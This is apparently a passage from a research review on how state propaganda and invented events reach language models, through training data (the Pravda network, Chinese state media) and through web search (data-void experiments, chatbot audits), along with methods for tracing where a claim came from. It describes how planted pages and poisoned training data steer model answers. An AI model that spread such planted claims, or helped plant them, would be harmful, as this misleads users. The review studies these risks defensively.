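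This is the only one of the six studies in which researchers changed the training data and observed the result, so it gives the strongest evidence of cause. But it probably exaggerates the effect, because the articles came near the end of training, and recent text tends to influence a model more than earlier text. The researchers repeated the experiment with Llama 3.1 but say they don't know how closely the experiment resembles the training of a commercial model.

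### The same question in two languages

If Chinese training text carries the state's slant, a commercial model should show more of it when answering in Chinese. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5, one to a question in Chinese and one to the same question in English. The researchers translated the answers so that the assistants couldn't tell which was which. For questions about China, the assistants judged the answer to the Chinese-language question more favourable 75.3 per cent of the time. For questions about other countries, the figure was 52.8 per cent, close to chance. When language models judged the answers instead, the rate for questions about China ranged from 68.8 per cent with Claude Sonnet to 88.2 per cent with Claude Opus.

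The fifth study found the same gap with questions that real users had asked about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party, so the gap can reach ordinary users. Neither study identifies its cause. People who write in Chinese may view China more kindly than people who write in English, with or without state direction.

Training models to avoid offence could also play a part. Osmonbekov (2026), in *‘Multi-part case study on China’s media’ finds that AI models can’t hallucinate*, describes tests by Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews the company's decisions. Ten models refused 34 per cent of requests for political criticism concerning five countries with restrictive speech laws, and 14 per cent concerning five freer countries. In nearly all of Gemini 3 Pro's refusals about Thailand and Cambodia, its reasoning mentioned criminal restrictions or laws against insulting the monarch.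 The tests measured refusals rather than how warmly models describe governments, but they show that a model can treat governments differently for reasons that have little to do with state newspapers.

The sixth study makes some of these alternatives less likely. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70 per cent of the speakers of their national language, so local media probably supply much of the text in that language. They asked four models about each country's leaders and institutions in the national language and in English. In countries with little press freedom, answers in the national language tended to favour those in power more than answers in English did. In the freest countries, there was little difference or a slight tendency the other way. General national pride would not easily explain that pattern. But the result is a correlation, and countries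 with a controlled press differ from those with a free press in other ways, such as how much their citizens publish online.

Both patterns persist in the reruns, which cover models from the first half of 2026 but not later ones such as Claude Opus 5.5. *Model Audit* reports that all nine newer models gave more favourable answers about China in Chinese than in English, and *Cross-National Audit* again finds more favourable answers where the press is less free. The reruns, unlike the original studies, leave out questions that a model refused in either language. That removed nearly a quarter of the questions in the China comparison for Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro.

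A model can also favour China in both languages and still have only a small gap between them. DeepSeek V4 Pro's Chinese answer was more favourable than its English one only 59 per cent of the time, because its English answers already favoured Beijing. *Cross-Model Audit* therefore compares different models' answers in the same language, and on that measure DeepSeek V4 Pro was the most favourable to China in both languages. A company could close the gap in its own model without making the answers less slanted, for instance by translating every question into English first.

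### Stance, events and intentions

All these comparisons measure stance, using questions such as whether a leader had done more good than harm or whether a country's courts were trustworthy. None of the questions was about whether a particular battle, meeting or attack had taken place. The closest to a factual test is a small supplementary study of vaccine schedules, which suggests that public health bodies also influence what models say in their national languages.

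The findings about stance may still help predict where models are most likely to treat invented events as real. Waight and colleagues expect an institution to have the most influence when it publishes a lot, words its key ideas consistently, and writes in a language that is rare in the training data and spoken mainly in one country. A fabricated event reported only by state media in such a language would meet all three conditions and would also be in a data void.

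The researchers believe that the influence so far has been unintentional. The Chinese state wrote for its own citizens, and crawlers later collected the text. State outlets often publish their articles for free, while some independent newspapers charge readers or sue to keep their work out of training data. In Good Authority, the researchers write that they have no evidence that governments deliberately tried to influence models in the past, but they warn that governments now have every reason to try.

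Some evidence suggests Russian intent to influence chatbots. beSpacific's *Politics Russia’s Wiki Warfare Tries to Distort Reality* quotes a Bloomberg report on 73 leaked files from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company. The files, dated from May 2023 to April 2026, describe plans to shape how people understand politics and how chatbots describe it, using media outlets, fake think tanks and reference sites modelled on Wikipedia. According to Euromaidan Press' *Russia is manipulating global AI chatbot ecosystems with fabricated websites* (2026), the United States, Britain and the European Union have sanctioned the company over disinformation. The plans don't show whether any model learned from the resulting material.

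### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected case of LLM grooming is the Pravda network, whose websites republish pro-Kremlin material in many languages. Viginum, the French government's disinformation watchdog, exposed the network in February 2024. DFRLab's *Russia’s so-called “Pravda” network expands worldwide* (2025) describes how the network then added sites aimed at almost every EU member and at French-speaking countries in the Sahel. DFRLab's *Sanctioned Kremlin-affiliated content persists via Pravda Network* (2026) found that the network was still republishing material from EU-sanctioned Russian outlets.

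Estimates of the network's size vary. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper about a multilingual language model, reports more than 190 websites and 3.6 million articles in 2024 alone. In *Link by link* (2025), the Institute for Strategic Dialogue, which studies extremism and disinformation, counts roughly 90 sites and more than 6 million articles since 2014. Most of these articles are copied from pro-Russian Telegram channels or state media. The network therefore spreads invented stories more than it creates them, and many of its pages may come from the same post.

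DFRLab searched Common Crawl for articles from the Pravda network's main English-language site. The archive held 37 in November 2024 and roughly 40,000 a year later. Slocum and colleagues also used about 40,000 documents, but to implant a single false claim, while the Pravda pages cover many different stories. If all 40,000 Pravda pages were in one monthly archive of 2.2 billion pages, they would make up one page in 55,000.

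DFRLab believes this material "will almost certainly skew future LLM responses" on subjects that matter to Russian foreign policy. The audit doesn't support such a firm prediction, because it counted archived pages and did not measure their effect on answers. It also cites a study of 250 documents, but that study was about trigger phrases, not false claims.

### What one model could reproduce

DFRLab also tested whether propaganda had passed from the archive into a model. It used the base version of Meta's large open model Llama 3.1 405B, which had not yet been fine-tuned into an assistant. Researchers typed in the opening of a known article and checked whether the model continued it correctly. Most of the Pravda network's articles are later than the model's knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so the researchers could not properly test the network this way and turned to older material.

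| Material | Presence in Common Crawl | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about biological laboratories in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| "Reliable Russian News", a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages from 2023 | No |
| Articles on sites in Glassbridge, a group of Chinese public relations firms that distribute state media | Pages without article text | No |
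| CGTN's press release about its Iraq War documentary, also on Glassbridge sites | Yes | Yes, almost word for word |
| English-language Pravda articles | Roughly 40,000 pages by November 2025 | Mostly too recent to test |

The RT article promoted a false Kremlin story about laboratories run by the United States and Ukraine, so DFRLab's result is evidence that a model learned the text of a falsehood. It is weaker evidence that the model believed the story. To test that, DFRLab would have had to ask a model about the laboratories without supplying the article's opening, preferably the assistant version that people use.

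DFRLab takes the failure to recover text from the Doppelgänger site as a sign that archived pages don't always reach a model. This is reasonable, because Meta removes duplicates and scores pages for quality before training. But the model could have trained on the site without being able to reproduce its text. Repetition makes memorisation more likely, and the archive held at least 17 copies of the RT article, while many of the Doppelgänger pages may have appeared only once.

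The model's age also limits the findings. In April 2026, DFRLab described it as roughly two generations behind the leading systems, and said it chose the model because few base models of that size are publicly available. Newer open models could have been trained on far more Pravda material, but their developers have also had more warning. The developers of *TildeOpen LLM*, for example, removed sites under EU sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their training data.

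### Copies and links on other sites

Removing the network's own sites doesn't remove everything that draws on them. For *Link by link*, ISD found 919 other websites that had linked to Pravda articles between July 2024 and July 2025. Analysts read one linking page from each of the 303 sites that published in English, and judged that 81 per cent of these pages treated the Pravda article as a credible source. Another 11 per cent mentioned its Russian origin without connecting it to an influence operation, and 3 per cent explained what the network was. In the remaining 5 per cent, the link was somewhere peripheral, such as the comments.

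More than three-quarters of the pages were on sites that mainly publish opinion or analysis, but ISD also lists The Atlantic, Politico and Forbes among the outlets that linked to the network as a legitimate source. A filter that discards unreliable sites would keep pages from outlets like these. The links could also raise the network's own pages in search results, because search engines often treat a link as a sign that a page is worth showing, even when the linking article disputes what the page says. This effect matters mostly for chatbots that search the web.

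The 81 per cent figure describes only how writers treated a source, and a page can cite a Pravda article for an accurate quotation. ISD did not count how many pages repeated a fabricated event, or check whether the pages were in any training collection. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) also found links to the network on Wikipedia, and raised the possibility that these links affect models, since developers commonly train on Wikipedia.

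Filtering by content instead of by site could catch some of the copies, but it is difficult. In *SWARM*, Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026) asked trained readers to label 2,183 search results in nine languages by whether they supported a recurring Russian propaganda narrative. A list of known propaganda outlets missed most of the supporting pages, because many were on mainstream sites. The best language model they tried scored 0.73 on a scale where 1 means finding every such page without a false alarm. Smaller language models often mistook a page about a narrative for one that endorsed it. These were search results, not training data, but a developer filtering training data would have to make the same distinction or risk discarding fact-checks along with the propaganda.

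### War scenarios and other fiction

There is much less to report on disclosed scenarios. A general search of research on fiction in training data found no study that had looked for *The 2020 Commission Report*, *Ghost Fleet* or *AI 2027* in an open collection, though searching for each title might find one. The filtering experiment by Tice and colleagues can't show whether such scenarios are present, because it removed all kinds of text about AI together.

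Broader surveys confirm that fiction is present. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorts the pages of a web collection by topic and format, and classes 1.9 per cent of it as creative writing. That share falls to 1.3 per cent when pages are selected by the method used for FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational text, and rises to 5.4 per cent under another widely used filter. A war story written as an official report might not be counted in this category, since a program that sorts pages by how they are written could easily class it as nonfiction.

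*Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* (2026) scores text in Dolma, another open collection, for storytelling features such as conflict, concrete detail and a clear sense of time. These features would not distinguish Lewis's missile strike from a reporter's account of a real one, because both have them.

Anyone can search Common Crawl's index by web address, as DFRLab did for the Pravda network, to find out whether the archive holds *AI 2027* or the reviews that quote Lewis's novel. Finding a page there would not show whether a developer had kept it in the training data, or whether processing had removed the words that mark it as fiction.

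## How often do chatbots that search the web repeat invented events?

A chatbot that searches the web can pick up a false story on the day it appears, even if its developer kept the source out of the training data. To measure how often this happens, auditors collect false stories that are already circulating, ask chatbots about them and score the answers. NPR and NewsGuard did this in mid-July 2026. They wrote two questions about each of 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or aligned groups had spread since December 2025, and put all 30 questions to the six chatbots most used in the United States: ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude.

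The chatbots corrected the falsehood in about three-quarters of their answers. In 12 of 180 answers, or 7 per cent, they did not challenge it at all (Abu-Fadel, 2026, *AI chatbots beat search engines at spotting foreign propaganda, NPR test finds*). NPR also ran the questions through four search engines. On 18 of 120 first pages of results, or 15 per cent, the only relevant links repeated the falsehood.

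The AI summaries that now appear above search results did worse than either. Most of the 62 summaries NPR collected corrected the story, but they failed more often than the links below them. Google's summaries were mostly right, Bing's were mostly wrong, and DuckDuckGo's were in between.

A page of search results passed if it had at least one relevant link that did not repeat the story uncritically, even if a reader had to scroll past several false ones. The search engines failed more often than the chatbots even on this lenient test. But one of the four search engines was Yandex, which is Russian, so the combined figure may not reflect what Google users see. The sample was also so small that two questions could account for all 12 chatbot failures, if all six chatbots failed both.

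### How NPR scored the answers

NPR checked whether each answer opened with an accurate yes or no or a challenge to the false premise, whether it accurately analysed the premise or the sourcing at any point, and whether it reached the right conclusion. NPR classed answers that did all three as debunks, those that did none as complete failures, and the rest as "muddled". If the 12 outright failures are the complete failures, roughly 33 answers were muddled. The failure rate is therefore 7 per cent if muddled answers count as passes and about 25 per cent if they count as failures.

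Meta AI's answer shows why the choice is difficult. It attributed a forged report to *Le Point* but included a late caveat, repeated at the end, that Meta AI could find no French or Ukrainian government confirmation of more than 20,000 illegal stays by Ukrainian soldiers.

That caveat addresses only one of the two fabricated events. The report's publication was also invented, so a reader who accepted the caveat could still believe that a well-known magazine had investigated the matter. NPR did not count such answers as debunks. Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, told NPR that a caveat is better than nothing but doubted that it makes up for several paragraphs of repeated disinformation.

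Google objected that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context and links. It also called the questions "rare" and unrepresentative of normal use. This second objection is easier to assess with the calculation written out:

chance of a false answer = share of questions about invented events × failure rate on those questions

NPR measured only how often the chatbots failed. Only the companies have the records needed to estimate how often people ask the kind of question NPR tested. That rate is probably very small for most people, but it would be much larger for an analyst who spends the day asking about obscure incidents abroad.

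Audits also change the products they test. Google said it had already updated some of the responses, and Bing no longer produces summaries for the failed queries that NPR shared with Microsoft. The same 30 questions might therefore get better results now, even if the tools are no better at handling new stories.

### From one answer in twenty to one in three

Earlier audits by NewsGuard found much higher rates. *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) reported that ten leading chatbots repeated false claims from the Pravda network 33 per cent of the time. NewsGuard put the rate at 35 per cent in August 2025. According to the technology news site The Decoder, NewsGuard said that chatbots had once refused to answer rather than risk repeating a falsehood, but had begun to draw on unreliable sources instead.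 NewsGuard's *Quarterly AI False Claim Monitor* (2026) gives a rate of more than 28 per cent for 11 chatbots in January 2026. These figures don't form a clear trend, because Sadeghi and Blachez's March audit covered only claims spread by the Pravda network, while the January audit used ten false claims on topics in the news.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, got a very different result from NewsGuard. On 22 April 2025, about a month after NewsGuard's report, they put 13 questions, five of them from that report, to ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Copilot and Grok-2. Only 21 of the 416 answers (5 per cent) supported a false claim.

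| Audit | Chatbots | Claims | Form of question | What counted as failure | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sadeghi and Blachez, March 2025 | 10 | From the Pravda network | Full set not published | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 4 | Kremlin claims, from famous to very obscure | Neutral, with a yes or no required | Confirming the claim | 5% |
| NewsGuard, January 2026 | 11 | 10 false claims in the news | Several user types | Repeating the claim | Over 28% |
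| NPR, July 2026 | 6 | 15 Russian, Chinese and Iranian narratives | Half neutral, half leading | No challenge at all | 7% |
| The same | 6 | The same | The same | Anything short of a debunk | About 25% |

The share of false claims that models fail to reject can depend heavily on which claims an auditor tests. Abu-Fadel reports that in a working paper by Wack and other researchers, models rejected 93 per cent of false narratives that a certified fact-checker had addressed and 76 per cent of those that none had. An auditor would therefore find a failure rate of 7 per cent using only the first kind and 24 per cent using only the second.

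The wording of the questions matters too. Alyukov and colleagues asked questions such as "Did Zelensky ban Truth Social?", which leaves a chatbot free to say no. In half of its questions, NPR treated the event as real and asked why it had happened. NewsGuard's audit of Claude also included questions from a "malign" user who wants help spreading the story. Claude repeated false claims in 3 of 20 answers to ordinary users and in 2 of 10 to the malign one, so including the malign user raises the rate from 15 to 17 per cent. The increase is small, but a chatbot can write propaganda on request without believing that the event happened, so the malign user's results are weak evidence of false belief.

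The scoring rules also differ. Alyukov and colleagues accuse NewsGuard of counting answers that repeated a claim together with answers that flagged it as disinformation, and of publishing neither its full list of questions nor its scoring scheme. Their own rule was lenient. They did not count ten answers as supporting disinformation, even though these presented a Pravda page as one side of "conflicting reports". Counting those ten would raise the rate from 5 to 7.5 per cent.

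A single chatbot can also shift an average. In the April study, Gemini gave 14 of the 21 bad answers, and the other three chatbots had a combined failure rate of only 2 per cent. The ten chatbots NewsGuard tested included less popular products. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* lists You.com and the French company Mistral's chatbot among them. The Decoder's *How easily can Russian propaganda fool AI models* cites NewsGuard's finding that Mistral's rate had held steady at 36.67 per cent.

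NewsGuard had publicly debunked five of the April claims a few weeks before Alyukov and colleagues asked the chatbots about them. By then the chatbots could have found the corrections, or the companies could have fixed the answers. This may explain part of the gap, though nobody has tested it.

The April study's 416 answers amount to roughly 52 separate tests, one for each pairing of chatbot and question. The researchers asked each chatbot every question eight times, in four sessions in Manchester and four in Bern, and the answers hardly varied, except Gemini's. The study's 5 per cent figure is good evidence that these four chatbots usually rejected these claims, but not that the risk is low on other subjects.

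### Grooming or data voids?

The two groups also disagree about why chatbots repeat Russian stories. Sadeghi (2025), in *AI and Data Voids*, blames LLM grooming for many of the failures. Sadeghi, an editor at NewsGuard, cites a January 2025 talk in Moscow by John Mark Dougan, an American who makes propaganda there. Dougan said that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Sadeghi thinks blocking the Pravda network's sites would not be enough, because in a May 2025 audit some chatbots had stopped citing them but still repeated the stories from other Russian sources.

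Alyukov and colleagues argue that data voids explain the results better than grooming does. Only 34 of their 416 answers linked to Pravda sites, and only four used the link to support a false claim. All 34 were answers to five narrow questions, such as whether the Pentagon supervises 13 biological laboratories in Armenia. Answers to broad questions, such as whether NATO forces are fighting in Ukraine, contained no links to Pravda sites. If grooming had worked, they say, the links would have appeared in answers to all kinds of questions.

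That argument is weaker than it looks, because a flood of propaganda would also affect obscure subjects first, where it has little competition. Both explanations therefore predict the pattern that the researchers found. Both can also be true, since people sometimes groom models by filling data voids. Alyukov and colleagues accept that a campaign could aim at voids but doubt that the Pravda network does, because it republishes pro-Kremlin material whether or not Western media have covered the subject.

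Researchers still disagree about whether the volume of propaganda matters. Sadeghi attributes the failures to "the saturation of the narrative" across many sites, while Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to a lack of better sources to cite. Removing copies of a story wherever they appear would help if Sadeghi is right, but publishing accurate accounts of neglected subjects would do more if Alyukov and colleagues are right.

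The case of an invented Danish pilot fits both views. Russia attacked the Ukrainian city of Kryvyi Rih on 17 January 2025. Russian state media then claimed the strike had killed Jepp Hansen, a Danish F-16 pilot training Ukrainian forces. Until then, according to Sadeghi, the name was associated only with an obscure nineteenth-century immigrant to the United States. A search for it would therefore have brought up the Russian story and little to contradict it. You.com and Meta's chatbot both repeated the claim as fact.

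Denmark's Defence Command told NewsGuard that month that several of its employees had that name but none was an F-16 instructor. No one had reason to write such a denial before the story appeared. An invented person therefore creates a data void, and the inventor's pages are usually the first to fill it. A question that left out the name, such as whether any Danish officer had died in Ukraine, would probably have brought up more reliable reporting.

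The chatbots probably found the story about the pilot through search, since models available in early 2025 would have had little or no training data from that January. State media invented the story deliberately, as Sadeghi argues. But the case is no evidence that a story has to appear on thousands of pages for chatbots to repeat it, because a few pages could have dominated the search results for a name that hardly anyone had used.

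Results in different languages also don't clearly support either side. Sadeghi reports that Pravda citations were especially common in answers in Gaelic, Finnish, Swedish, Danish and Norwegian, which have relatively few reliable pages. But NewsGuard also found worse performance in Russian, Chinese and Spanish, which have plenty of text online. It attributes this to weak fact-checking, limited press freedom and a large amount of state-affiliated news. Voids can also lead to errors when nobody is trying to mislead the chatbot. ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) points out that American voting rules differ between states and often between counties, so a chatbot may struggle to answer questions about them accurately.

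### When researchers plant the invention

An audit of real propaganda can't show how a chatbot would have answered if the propaganda had never appeared. Researchers can get closer to showing this by publishing their own material on a subject with little or no other coverage and then asking chatbots about it.

Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, planted a single page for each of 56 topics. They then questioned ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar Pro in neutral, excited and sceptical tones. The planted page turned up in 31 per cent of answers: 28.6 per cent used its content and linked to it, 1.0 per cent used the content without a link, and 1.4 per cent gave only the link. Only 26.8 per cent of the answers that used the content included a warning, so about 22 per cent of all answers passed on planted content without one.

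The 31 per cent measures exposure rather than event belief, because a chatbot can report what a page claims without endorsing it. The conditions also favoured the planted page, since the questions used its key terms and there was little else to find. The figure therefore isn't comparable with NPR's 7 per cent. The result is still relevant to the dispute about volume, because claims from a single page often appeared in answers when the page had little competition. Sceptical questions reduced the rate only slightly, but the sample was too small to rule out moderate effects of tone or of the choice of chatbot.

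Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a researcher at the University of Gothenburg, created a better-known example, a made-up eye condition called bixonimania that was supposedly linked to screens and blue light. She described it in blog posts and in two preprints (papers published without peer review). This example is closer to a disclosed scenario because the methods section stated that the whole paper was made up. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she explains that the lead author's name translates as "the Lying Loser" and that the acknowledgements thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

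Chatbots repeated the invented condition anyway. According to Smithsonian Magazine, Microsoft's Copilot was already answering questions about bixonimania in April 2024. When Osmanovic Thunström described only the symptoms, chatbots first suggested real conditions such as allergies and conjunctivitis. They suggested bixonimania after she ruled those out and mentioned screens.

Osmanovic Thunström recalls that chatbots picked up the blog posts "immediately". Developers take months to train and release a model, so the speed suggests that some of the chatbots found the pages by searching, although she presents the experiment as a lesson about training data and points to Common Crawl as the likely route. She did not report how many questions she asked or how often the condition came up, so the experiment shows that chatbots can repeat an invented condition but gives no rate.

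People missed the labels too. A peer-reviewed journal article cited one of the preprints and described bixonimania as an emerging condition, which gave chatbots a more respectable source to find. If experts can miss a plain statement that a paper is invented, a label on a war scenario may not stop it from being taken as fact either, though no published experiment has tested this. Bixonimania would now be a poor test of new chatbots, because it has a Wikipedia page and many articles explain the hoax.

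### Do fact-checks fill the void?

If a shortage of reliable pages causes the failures, publishing a correction should reduce them. Wack's working paper supports this, as models did better on narratives that fact-checkers had addressed. But fact-checkers tend to choose prominent stories, which also attract other reliable coverage, so the gap between 93 and 76 per cent may exaggerate the effect of the fact-checks. The researchers also found signs that corrections in a model's training data improve its later answers, though Abu-Fadel describes that analysis as exploratory.

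In February 2026, the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026) began putting a neutral question to ChatGPT, Grok and several Gemini models just before it published an article correcting a false claim, then asking the same question afterwards. In five months it recorded 39 major errors. Many involved real or artificial images attached to the wrong event. For example, Grok identified a 2022 fire in Saudi Arabia as a fire in Tel Aviv during Iranian missile attacks, and ChatGPT mistook a video game clip of a fighter jet for footage of Israel's missile defences.

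After fact-checks appeared, the chatbots corrected some of their errors but not others. Every model that had accepted a fake picture of a damaged Ryanair window changed its answer. Grok and one Gemini model corrected their answers about a fake image of Earth supposedly taken on the Artemis II space mission, but two other Gemini models did not. Grok continued to describe a fake picture of a human chain around an Iranian power plant as real. It also stopped repeating a false quotation attributed to New York's mayor, Zohran Mamdani, but then claimed that he was not the mayor.

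The models cited Full Fact's articles in several of the improved answers, which is more direct evidence than Wack's comparison. However, other coverage may have appeared in the same period, and Full Fact doesn't say how many questions it asked in total, so readers can't calculate a failure rate. Google objected that the charity had used outdated models through a channel for developers, and said its public website consistently debunked the same claims. OpenAI made a similar point about ChatGPT and added that the prompts had contained links to social media posts instead of the images and videos themselves. Full Fact's figures are therefore a better guide to whether a correction can change an answer than to how often the public sees these errors.

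Part of the problem is finding the right evidence, because a correction is of little use if the chatbot doesn't retrieve it. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* summarises a study of 15 models and more than 6,000 political claims. The study found that models judged claims better when researchers supplied selected fact-checking material. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy researcher, suggests that users ask a chatbot to look at the evidence and sources again after its first answer. He told NPR that the second attempt is usually better.

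### The Estonian benchmark, a test without search

The Institute of the Estonian Language released a benchmark in June 2026 that tested 60 models without search. The models answered 75 questions in three languages about 14 Russian propaganda narratives. Some questions were neutral, and others were biased or manipulative. Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, scored each answer from 1 to 5, where 1 meant that the answer repeated Russian talking points. The Decoder reports that Anthropic's Claude models took the top places, led by Claude Fable 5 with an overall score of 95.2. Models from Nvidia and Alibaba came next, and Mistral's were in the bottom third.

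The benchmark mainly tests stance, because its single score doesn't distinguish between believing that a false event happened and using a sympathetic tone. The models had no web access, so the scores reflect their training, including any training to reject propaganda. The scores can't predict what the same model would do after finding a forged article.

Anthropic also makes the model that did the scoring, which may have favoured answers written in a style like its own. Disinformation experts at Propastop, an Estonian organisation, validated the scoring, which reduces this concern without removing it. Scoring the same answers with another company's model would be a simple way to check for this bias. The Institute of the Estonian Language openly publishes the results and methods of its leaderboard, *Keelemudelite mõõdupuu*, which includes this benchmark. Mistral's low position is easier to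 trust than the order at the top, because NewsGuard had found a high failure rate for the company's chatbot using a different method.

Shabat, Guy and Radinsky (2026) found in *Propaganda Signals in LLMs* that models have stable leanings on the war in Ukraine that standard tests of factual accuracy miss. Chatbots can also deny real events. Samokhodskyi, the founder of Policy Genome, writes in the *Kyiv Independent* that Alice, Yandex's assistant, told Russian-speaking users that the massacre in Bucha was staged. Reliable evidence about Bucha is plentiful, so a data void probably doesn't explain that answer.

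## Can an invented claim be traced to its origin?

Auditors know in advance that a story is false, but most readers of a chatbot's answer do not. One way to find out is to check the story's provenance, the record of where it came from and who handled it. A claim can have a different provenance from the document that contains it.

A document's provenance covers who published it, when, and whether anyone has altered it since. The forged *Le Point* video fails this check because the magazine never made the report. A claim's provenance covers who first made it and what that person saw, measured or read. A claim about an event should trace back to a witness, an instrument or a record from the time.

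Jeffrey Lewis's commission report easily passes a check of whether the document is genuine, since Lewis did write it, it came out in 2018, and many of the sources in its notes exist. But the airliner shootdown it describes fails a check of the claim itself, because the only source is Lewis, who made it up. The genuine citations support only the statements around the shootdown, so a checker who only counts real citations will rate the book highly.

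A genuine source can also fail most document checks. For example, the first photograph of a real explosion may come from someone who was there but posted it from an anonymous account with no history.

Researchers have five main ways of tracing a model's output, and all of them lead to documents. Someone still has to read those documents to find out where their authors got the claim.

| Method | What it needs | What it returns | Can outsiders use it on a closed model? |
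|---|---|---|---|
| Looking up an address in a web archive | The page's address | Saved copies and their dates | Only to show that the page was available |
| Searching training data for matching text | The training data | Documents with the same wording | Only by searching a similar open collection |
| Asking the model to complete a passage | The passage and access to the model | Signs that the model learned the wording | Yes, with many misses |
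| Estimating influence | The weights and the training data | A ranking of documents by estimated effect | No |
| Training the model to cite | Control over training | The model's own statement of its source | Only if the developer has done it |

### Archives and text search

Anyone can look up a page in Common Crawl's archive with little effort. The date of the first saved copy proves that the page existed by then, which can expose a page backdated to look like an early report. It doesn't prove that the page was new on that date, or that any developer trained on it.

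The lookup also depends on knowing which addresses to search for. In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi, who works on training data for language models, describes checking archives from 2013 to 2024 for the Pravda network. Brandizzi first searched for addresses containing "pravda" but soon switched to a list of 306 known domains. "Pravda" means "truth" in Russian and is common in newspaper names, including that of the independent Ukrainska Pravda, so a search for it finds unrelated sites. It also misses network sites with other names.

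Text search starts from the wording of the answer instead. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares a model's answer with all of the model's training data. The largest model it covered at launch was trained on 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens. The tool takes about 4.5 seconds for an average answer of 458 tokens.

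It is fast because the developers sort the training text in advance. They treat every position in the text as the start of a passage and put all these passages in order, like entries in a dictionary. A program can then find a phrase by repeatedly halving the list, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion positions. This index comes from *Infini-gram* (2024), which used it to predict words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the rule, which in words is:

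P(next word) = count(longest matching context followed by that word) ÷ count(longest matching context)

The longest matching context is the longest run of words that ends just before the gap and also occurs somewhere in the data. If it occurs 40 times and "Kashin" follows it 30 times, the predicted probability of "Kashin" is 75 per cent. The counts matter more than the prediction for tracing, because they show how often a phrase occurs in the training text. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) uses a different index to extend exact search to internet-scale text.

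OLMoTrace finds the longest stretches of an answer that appear word for word in the training data. Most of these are ordinary phrases, so it keeps only the most distinctive, one for every 20 tokens in the answer. It scores each stretch by multiplying together the frequencies of its tokens, and the lowest scores count as the most distinctive. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each stretch it kept and ranks all the documents by how closely their words match the whole conversation.

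In one example, a model wrote a story in the style of Tolkien, and the tool matched the words "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. A similar match could show a reader that a sentence about a missile strike also appears in a novel. But the reader might not realize that the source is a novel, because the tool displays 80 tokens around a match and up to 500 on request, too few to reach from the middle of Lewis's book to its subtitle. For most web documents, the reader can also see the original address, which may be a better clue.

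An early version of the tool retrieved documents for 98 conversations, and a human expert rated them from 0 to 3. The top document averaged 1.90 and the top five averaged 1.43. These scores measure whether a document was on the right topic. Liu and colleagues warn that users should not treat a match as the cause of an answer or evidence for it. A model may have learned a claim from a document that words it differently, which the tool would not find.

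### Completing a passage

People without access to a model's training data can type in the start of a known text and check whether the model continues it, as DFRLab did with an RT article and an open model from Meta. Waight and colleagues got commercial models from OpenAI and Anthropic to complete some Chinese state phrases, so DFRLab goes too far when it writes that this test is impossible with conversational models such as ChatGPT. But if such a model fails to complete a passage, that is only weak evidence that the passage was absent from its training data, because, as DFRLab notes, the fine-tuning that makes these models assistants hides what they have memorised.

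Even with an ideal model, testing whether it can recite a text would reveal little about whether it learned a claim from that text, because memorising a text and learning its facts are separate processes. Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured both in their study of invented events. With a small share of fiction in the training text, models could eventually recite some of the fictional documents exactly. When fiction made up half or more of the text, the models seemed only to memorise the wording, without ever getting better at related documents they hadn't seen. The researchers conclude that the conditions for reciting a text may differ from those for learning what it reports.

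A completion test can therefore mislead in both directions. A model may recite a propaganda article without using its claims in other answers, or it may answer questions about a fabricated event even though it can't reproduce a sentence from any report on that event.

### Which documents moved the answer?

Influence methods are meant to answer a causal question, namely how a model's answer would change if developers removed one document and trained the model again. Retraining once for every document would be impossibly expensive, so researchers estimate the effect from the finished model:

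influence(d, q) = g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(d)

Here g(d) is the gradient for document d, a list of numbers showing how the model's error on that document changes as each weight changes. g(q) is the corresponding list for the answer in question. If the two lists point in similar directions, learning the document also made the answer more likely. The matrix H corrects for how sharply the error curves as the weights change. In a toy model with two weights and no correction, if g(q) is (2, 1), a document with gradient (1, 1) scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, and one with gradient (1, −2) scores 0.

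For years researchers used these scores on large models without checking whether the top-ranked documents contained what the model had learned. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked this in *Under the Influence* by training pairs of small models. They trained one model in each pair on all the text and the other on the same text without the sentences relevant to a set of facts, such as sentences that mention both Warsaw and Poland. They then looked at which sentences the influence methods ranked highest for the facts that only the first model had learned.

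The results for facts were poor. For a model trained on public-domain and openly licensed text, at most 35 per cent of the best method's top ten sentences mentioned both halves of the fact. For a model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was at most 26 per cent. With another leading method on the Wikipedia model, 66 per cent of the top sentences contained only one of the two names. Some were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." These scored highly partly because the researchers had scaled all gradients to the same length, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text.

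These models were small and were trained on at most 5.6 billion tokens of text. But Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 billion and 35 billion weights. In that study, documents supporting a fact appeared among the 500 highest-ranked in only 30 to 55 per cent of cases.

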